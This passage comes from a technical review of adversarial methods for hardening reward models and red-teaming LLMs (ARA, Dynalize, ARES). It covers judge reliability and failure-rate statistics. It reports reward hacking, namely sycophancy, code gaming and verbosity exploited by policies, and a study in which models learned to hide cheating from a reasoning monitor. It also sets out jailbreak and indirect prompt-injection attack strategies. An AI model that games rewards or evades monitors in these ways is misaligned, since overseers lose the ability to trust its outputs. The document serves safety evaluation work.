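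That explanation is doubtful, because the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains. A retrained reward model scores every answer throughout training too. Both learned from attacks beforehand and then stayed fixed, so the comparison does not show that adapting during policy training helps. It fits better with the explanation that a separate classifier can use information in the activations that the reward model discards when it reduces them to one number. The team defends freezing the Auditor on the grounds that the Hacker tried harder to evade it than an ordinary policy would. But the gated reward also increases when the policy raises the Auditor's rating, so the policy might find the Auditor's errors in a much longer run.

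Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, does keep changing while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for an undesirable habit that the reward model seems to favour. It describes the habit in words, and a smaller model then checks every new answer for it. If $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the set of active penalties at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 when an answer shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

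$$r_t(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t}h_j(x,y).$$

A penalty expires when none of the sampled answers triggers it. With $\lambda=0.5$, the counselling policy finished at 3.80 on its outside benchmark, compared with 3.37 when trained with the reward model alone. The creative writing policy finished at 60.5, compared with 54.8. Dynalize also reached higher peak scores, so it did more than postpone the decline.

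Dynalize's weakness for safety is that it reacts to a habit only after the habit has spread. The "Okay" openings multiplied just as they had without Dynalize until a penalty covered them. That delay hardly matters for a verbal tic, but one usable fraud plan is already a failure. Dynalize accepts a new penalty only if the habit appears in answers to at least two prompts. If 1% of all answers were harmful, spread evenly over the prompts, a sample of 32 would meet that condition only about 4% of the time. At least one of the 40 checks in a 200-step run would probably meet it, but perhaps after many updates had reinforced the behavior.

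### Errors that several evaluators share

Beigi and colleagues also argue that Adv-RM did worse than ARA because searching for disagreement between two reward models works badly for sycophancy and code gaming, where both models learned the same biases from their training data. If both favour agreeing with the user, a sycophantic answer causes no disagreement and the search misses it.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give this argument a precise form. Suppose $J$ evaluators score the same answer, and each one's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a part of its own, $u_j$. If all these parts are independent and the $u_j$ have equal variance, then

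$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Adding evaluators reduces their individual errors but not the error they all share. Disagreement between evaluators depends only on the individual errors, so it can be close to zero even when all of them are badly wrong.

Optimisation makes the evaluators' shared error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab consider a policy that writes $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors are roughly normal, and leaving aside any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the average error. If the shared error $c$ and each evaluator's separate error $u$ both have variance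 1, and $K=100$, this bound is about 3.4 with 4 evaluators and 3.0 with 100. If the evaluators shared no error, it would fall from 1.5 to 0.3.

No calculation on the evaluators' scores alone can show how large their shared error is. If every evaluator scores a fraud plan 3 points too high, the scores are the same as if every evaluator were correct and the plan were 3 points better. The developer therefore needs some outside measure of quality.

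In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the evaluator was a group of four language models from different families, one of them the policy itself. The reward was their average confidence that a solution was correct. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. The same had happened with a single evaluator, although the group's reward curve was smoother. Using different model families evidently does not guarantee different errors. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from all rounds brought no significant gain over using the latest one.

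ARA does not rely on disagreement because the Auditor reads activations, which contain more information than a score. But the Auditor learned to distinguish honest activations from exploitative ones using human preferences and task measures, so it also depends on outside information.

### Exploits that carry over between tasks

Beigi and colleagues also trained the Hacker on one kind of exploit and tested it on others. Training on code gaming alone raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised its code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A developer who sees a policy exploit its reward in one area therefore has reason to look for exploits in others.

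The defence transferred less consistently. Auditors trained on sycophancy could detect length bias fairly well, and vice versa, rating a genuine answer above an exploit about 75% to 77% of the time. Using ARA trained on sycophancy also cut average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens.

Transfer to and from code gaming was weak. The sycophancy Auditor ranked code examples correctly 58% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, yet ARA with this Auditor lowered code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. Much of that reduction may have come from making the reward weaker or noisier overall, since a KL penalty alone lowered code gaming on Llama 2 7B by a similar amount, from 60.8% to 47.9%. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit can therefore seem to work against another that it barely detects.

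### Grounding from outside the loop

The main objection to adapting both models is that they may settle on a shared shortcut. Wang and colleagues warn that if the policy and the evaluator learn only from each other, training can drift from the intended goal while each appears to improve by the other's standard.

Suppose the reward model scores a fraud plan 1 point above a refusal. If a person labels the refusal as better, the Bradley–Terry loss narrows the gap, with a gradient of magnitude 0.73. If the label comes from the reward model's own scores, the plan is labeled as better and the loss widens the gap, with a gradient of magnitude 0.27. Each further round of such labels reinforces the mistake. Meanwhile, the policy writes more fraud plans, so more of these pairs enter the reward model's training data.

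The risk is greatest when one model is both policy and evaluator. *URPO* (2025) describes a language model that answers open-ended prompts and then scores its own answers. For the first 100 steps, it trained only on problems with checkable answers and on existing preference data, where it was rewarded for ranking answers in the known order. Training on its own scores was added after that, and both earlier kinds of data stayed in the mixture. Wang and colleagues read the results as evidence that self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable evaluator without human preference data.

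The other designs also draw on information from outside the loop.

| Design | What changes | Outside grounding | Errors that the grounding could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| APO | Policy and reward model, in alternating epochs | Answers by GPT-4 and human preference pairs | Mistakes by GPT-4, and good answers that the method labels as worse |
| Cooper | Policy and reward model, at every step | Reference answers and a rule-based checker | Exploits unlike the rewritten wrong solutions |
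| ARA | Hacker and Auditor first, then the policy alone | Human-preferred answers that pass a task measure | Faults in the preference data |
| Dynalize | Policy and a list of penalties | Human preferences and a separate language model that reads the answers | Rare behavior, or behavior that the reading model does not find undesirable |

The measure used for grounding can itself be wrong. Afrin and Shihab show that when a developer uses a single stronger judge to measure quality, that judge's random errors look exactly like an error shared by all the evaluators under test. Using two measures with independent errors solves this, and they recommend measures of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. Harmful requests have no exact checker, so the second measure would probably have to be human judgment.

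A policy may also learn to evade whatever monitors it. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating on coding tasks. The monitor worked well when it only observed, but when its verdict became part of the reward, models learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning.

None of these studies measured whether adapting the evaluator makes a policy refuse more harmful requests. Cooper concerns mathematics, ARA sycophancy, length and code, and Dynalize counselling and fiction. APO comes closest because it used Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data, but its raters gave a single verdict on helpfulness and harmlessness together. The studies may still be relevant to safety, because Wang and colleagues review experiments in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later cooperated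 with malicious goals in other settings.

Joint red-teaming could supply some of the missing grounding. The ARES attacker is designed to write harmful requests, so refusal is the better answer whichever response the reward model scores higher. A developer could repeat this search during training and add each new failure to the reward model's data. However, the filter and the judge in ARES are language models too, so repeating the search would not find the disguised requests that they miss.

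## How far the measurements can be trusted

The ARES discovery rate fell from 63.5% in the first search to 4.3% in the second, which attacked the repaired pipeline. Sampling noise cannot explain a drop that large. But what the 4.3% means depends on how the second attacker compared with the first and how reliably the judge recognised failures.

### The second search

Liang and colleagues do not specify the attacker, component lists or judge used in the second search, nor do they report the number of attempts or the split by failure type. Presumably they ran the same search again. If so, the before-and-after comparison is fair, but the second search was an easy test because the pipeline had just trained on failures that the same attacker found with the same components.

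ARES's adaptive search also becomes less effective as failures become rare, because it changes its weights only after a successful attack. About two in three attempts succeeded in the first round, but at a 4.3% success rate only about one in 23 would. If the team kept the limit of 15,000 attempts, the second search would have ended with about 645 failures instead of 4,000, and it would have stayed closer to uniform sampling for much longer. Starting from the first round's final weights might not have helped, because those weights favour the components that supplied much of the repair data.

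The repaired policy gave less than fully safe answers to 4% of the RedTeam prompts, which apparently came from the first search. The second search therefore did hardly better than these old prompts. Either few new weaknesses remained, or the search kept producing the same kinds of prompt.

A fresh attacker could help tell these apart. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) trained attackers by reinforcement learning, with Llama Guard 2 as the scorer. Their baseline attacker tended to settle on a few easy topics, even though its training objective encouraged variety. Their own method periodically fine-tunes the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then resets the attacker to its starting parameters so that it has to search for different attacks.

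The team hardened models with each method's prompts, then tested each model against the other method's attacker. The new attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against the model hardened with the baseline's prompts, while the baseline attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against the model hardened with the new method. The new method added 6% to the training time, so much longer training does not explain the difference. A pipeline that resists one attacker may still be vulnerable to another, and the ARES rate of 4.3% does not rule this out.

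Liang and colleagues' run with a Ministral attacker gives some evidence that the ARES repair transfers across attackers. They report a single RedTeam baseline for this run and the one with a Qwen attacker, so the two repaired policies apparently faced the same test prompts. If the Qwen attacker generated those prompts, the policy repaired with Ministral's findings had never trained against the attacker used to test it. It still gave fully safe answers to 95% of the prompts, compared with 96% for the policy repaired with the Qwen attacker's findings.

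However, both attackers had about 8 billion parameters and seem to have used the same component lists and instructions, so they were writing much the same kind of attack. According to *CHASE* (2026), a paper on training an attacker and a defender, earlier adversarial training methods usually trained and tested on the same family of attacks. The attacker's strength also matters. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model became more robust when it trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against a 7-billion-parameter one.

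### How much of the 4.3% judge error could produce

To validate the judge, Liang and colleagues drew 100 prompts and answers at random from the discovery phase. Three security researchers labelled each answer safe or unsafe, using the judge's own rubric. They agreed with all of the judge's "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" labels, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between annotators. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rescored the same answers and matched 98% of the judge's "safe" labels and 97% of its "unsafe" labels.

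These figures describe a sample in which unsafe answers were probably common. After the repair, nearly all answers are safe, so even a low rate of false alarms can account for most of the remaining failures.

Let $\theta$ be the true share of unsafe answers, $q_1$ the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate is

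$$p=q_1\theta+f(1-\theta).$$

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this relation to correct a judge's raw results. Solving it for the true rate gives

$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{q_1-f}.$$

The ARES validation does not report $f$ directly. The 96% is the share of flagged answers that really were unsafe, while $f$ is the share of safe answers that the judge flagged. Converting one into the other requires the share $u$ of sampled answers that the judge flagged, which the team does not publish. If all the answers labelled safe really were safe, then

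$$f=\frac{0.04\,u}{1-0.96\,u}.$$

The RedTeam test set gives one estimate of $u$. If those prompts are a random sample of the recorded failures, the policy failed on about 72% of them, which is 46% of all first-round attempts. Out of 100 answers, the judge would then have flagged 46, including about 2 that were safe. The other 54 were also safe, so the judge would have wrongly flagged about 2 of 56 safe answers, or 3.3% using unrounded counts.

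The next table applies this estimate and two others to the second round. It assumes that the judge catches every unsafe answer, that its false-alarm rate did not change after the repair, and that the 4.3% contains no reward-only failures.

| Share of first-round answers flagged | False-alarm rate | True failure rate behind a measured 4.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 46% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
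| 60% | 5.7% | 0% |

Judge error alone could produce the whole 4.3% if the judge flagged more than about 53% of the sample. The sample is also too small to show whether it did, because two false alarms among 56 safe answers are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.4% to 12%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a corrected rate with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test answers and the human-labelled sample, and for ARES that interval would include zero.

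False alarms make the repair look less effective than it was, and missed harm makes it look more effective. If the judge caught only half of the unsafe answers and raised no false alarms, a measured 4.3% would mean a true rate of 8.6%. That is still far below the first-round rate, so judge error of this size cannot explain the improvement. However, the remaining risk could be several percentage points higher or lower than measured.

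The larger uncertainty is whether the judge performs as well after the repair as before it. All 100 validation answers came from the unrepaired pipeline. Liang and colleagues report that the remaining failures often involved complex reasoning or requests people could disagree about. A judge is most likely to err on such cases, so the 96% agreement from the first round may not apply to them. The team also argues that removing these failures would typically cause much more over-refusal, but it reports no second repair to test this.

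Fiedler found that the same judge graded some models' answers much more accurately than others'. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a Youden's $J$ of 0.38 when grading a Qwen model but only 0.09 when grading a Gemma model, where 1 is a perfect judge and 0 is no better than chance. That test concerned correctness rather than harm, and the repaired ARES policy differs less from the original than Qwen does from Gemma. Still, the repair deliberately changed how the policy answers harmful requests, so a developer would need new human labels to measure the judge's accuracy after the repair.

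Small differences between repair methods are less reliable than the large drop in the discovery rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example of two systems that both fail on half of all attacks. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but it raises more false alarms on one and misses more harm on the other, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The 5-point gap on HarmBench between policy-only repair and full repair with 2,000 samples could likewise be partly due to the judge making different errors on the two policies' answers.

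*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), another audit of safety judges, found much worse results than the ARES validation did. It compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 answers to attacks on four models. On sets balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy also varied with the combination of attack and model.

The audit included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. People considered only 22% of the included answers harmful, by the published counts. This made the test harder than ordinary judging, and it could not measure how much harm the flagging judge had missed. The ARES judge probably does better than chance, since it mostly separates refusals from compliance. The audit is a better guide to borderline answers, which seem to make up much of what remains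 after the repair.

The audit also found some types of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were often wrong. DeepSeek's agreement with the ARES judge is therefore weaker evidence than the human labels. The two checks can be compared in only one place, where DeepSeek disagreed with 2% of the labels that all three people had confirmed as safe.

Even the human labels show only whether the judge applied its rubric correctly, not whether an answer could hurt anyone, because the annotators follow the same rubric. That rubric also prohibits tailored medical, legal or financial advice and political campaigning, which many people would not consider harmful in every case. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of supposedly harmful prompts and found that only one of the ten prompts on political activities clearly broke the policy it was meant to test.

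### Four models from one family

In the main ARES experiment, the policy, reward model, attacker and judge all come from the Qwen family. Skywork's preference data and the ShieldGemma filter, from Google's Gemma family, add some variety. But if Qwen models share a blind spot, the attacker may not test for a certain harm, and the policy may cause it when a user asks. The reward model may then approve the answer and the judge may pass it, in which case ARES would record no failure.

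*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that judge models favour answers from their own model family. Models from four families compared answers written by models from all four. Because a good judge should prefer a strong family's answers, the study separated favouritism from quality by keeping the answering family fixed and varying the judge. Qwen answers received 7.6 percentage points more support from the Qwen judge than from the other judges, and the other families showed increases of 3.4 to 8.4 points. Familiarity may partly explain this, because text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token.

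Other results are less consistent. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own family, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model checked a Qwen judge's decisions, and GPT-4o corrected three of four kinds of bias better than another Qwen model did.

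None of these studies measured whether a judge misses harmful answers from its own model family. Constant leniency would lower the failure rates in both ARES rounds, so it could not by itself cause the drop from 63.5% to 4.3%. Leniency would matter more if the repair taught the policy a style that makes a Qwen judge more likely to rate harmful answers as safe.

The team's two checks each replace one Qwen model. The Ministral run replaces the attacker and apparently keeps the same judge. The DeepSeek check replaces the judge, but only for 100 answers from before the repair. No published result tests the repaired pipeline with both a non-Qwen attacker and a non-Qwen judge, and none replaces the Qwen policy or reward model.

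The human check is the best evidence against a shared blind spot in the judge, because the annotators found no harmful answers among those it had passed. But if they checked 54 such answers, up to about 5% of all the answers the judge passed could still be harmful. The check also covers only requests that a Qwen attacker wrote.

### Whether the judge is independent of the repair

Reviewers of the ARES paper repeatedly raised concerns about its dependence on a model as judge. Liang and colleagues reply that they use the judge only in the discovery phase and that it supplies no reward during repair, which in their view breaks any circular dependency.

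The reply answers one serious worry, because the policy can't learn by trial and error to exploit the judge's mistakes, unlike in AdvGame. But the judge also decides which answers count as policy failures, and so helps select the repair data. It also computes the safety rate, the main measure of success.

Suppose the judge counts a fraud plan as a refusal whenever the plan opens with a warning. The search then records no policy failure for such plans, so the repair data never include them as policy mistakes. After the repair, the safety rate could reach 100% even if the policy still writes these plans, because the judge would again score them as safe.

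The process can also fail to catch a false alarm. Suppose the judge flags a cautious and legitimate answer as unsafe, and the reward model scores that answer above a refusal. ARES would record a joint failure and train the reward model to score the refusal higher. The policy would then learn to refuse, and the judge would rate it as safer. Part of the measured gain would reflect agreement with the judge rather than greater safety. Wrongful refusals on XSTest, the over-refusal test, rose only slightly, which limits how often this could have happened.

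RewardBench comes with its own labels, so its results do not depend on the judge. The repaired reward model's gain on DoNotAnswer is therefore independent evidence that the first stage of the repair worked. There is no such evidence for the policy, because the ARES judge rated its answers even on the outside prompts from HarmBench and StrongReject. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's blind spots limit what the whole method can achieve.

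### An attacker who knows the defence

ARES is adaptive in that its search learns from past successes, but the usual standard in computer security is stricter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test a defence against attackers who know its design and devote considerable resources to defeating it.

An attacker who had read the ARES paper would avoid the short professional messages that the pipeline trained on. The attacker might instead spread a harmful request over a conversation or hide it among harmless questions, as in the batch prompts that Kim and colleagues tested. The attacker might also imitate the alarming but harmless requests in FalseReject, which the repair teaches the policy to answer. ARES did not test any of these attacks, because its search has no information about how the repair works.

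In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limitation of adversarial training with human-written or otherwise fixed attack data. These datasets are small, so models overfit to them and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The OpenAI team therefore trained an attacker against many defenders that were learning at the same time. The attacker could query a defender, read the result and revise its attack before submitting it. In the team's tests, the attacker succeeded more often when it made more queries.

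How serious a rate of 4.3% is depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 4.3% chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If the true rate is 1%, as in the middle row of the table, that chance is still about 40%.

For an attacker with one particular goal, the average rate is even less informative. A discovery rate of 4.3% could mean that each harmful request succeeds 4.3% of the time, or that 4.3% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. After 50 attempts at every request, the attacker would have succeeded on about 89% of requests in the first case and 4.3% in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found that repetition can have a large effect when they sent plain harmful prompts 50 times each, with unusually random sampling, to an old Llama 2 model. At least one answer counted as a success for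 83% of the prompts.

ARES also covers only part of what a current AI system does. Its tests use single-turn text, and Liang and colleagues warn that it may miss rare harms and harms that involve long contexts, images or other media. They did not design it to stop optimised suffixes, and they leave tool use, code generation and interaction between several agents to future work. None of the four ARES components describes attacks like many of GPT-Red's, in which the harmful instruction arrives in a file or search result that the model reads while working for an innocent user.

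Both target models were also small. A larger policy may recognise more disguised requests, but it can give more capable help when it fails to refuse one. The ARES results do not show which effect would be stronger.

### A stronger test

A better test of the repaired pipeline would be feasible, since 2,000 attempts at the speed of the first ARES search would take about three hours on the same hardware. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance and keeping the versions of the tested models unchanged. The judge's version should also stay unchanged.

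The developer would give 2,000 attempts each to the original attacker, for comparison, and to other attackers that played no part in the repair. These would include a model from another family that uses a different search method, and a person or model that knows how the repair worked. *DACE* (2026) shows how to make such a comparison fair. It changed only the attacker model within four existing attack frameworks and kept the judge, the number of queries and the other settings the same. A separate run with 50 attempts at each of a few hundred fixed requests would show whether failures are spread thinly across requests or concentrated on certain ones.

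For every attempt, the reward model would score the policy's own answer as well as the attacker's harmful and safe ones. The developer could then report reward-only, policy-only and joint failures separately. If 2,000 attempts produced no joint failures, the developer could be 95% confident that this attacker's true rate of joint failures was below about 0.15%, provided the labels were right.

People would check those labels. At a discovery rate of 4.3%, they would read about 86 recorded failures and a random sample of 600 answers that the judge had passed. If they found no harm in that sample, the judge was probably missing harm in fewer than 0.5% of the answers it passed. Each attacker would need about 690 labels, compared with 100 in the whole ARES validation. The labels would also give the judge's accuracy for each policy and attacker, which Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting.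 Repeating the experiment with policies and reward models from other families, including pairs from different families, would show how much the results depend on Qwen.

The last step would be to run another round of ordinary RLHF with the repaired reward model and then search for failures again. This is the most direct test of whether the repair removed joint failures, because further training should reduce policy-only failures and increase joint ones.
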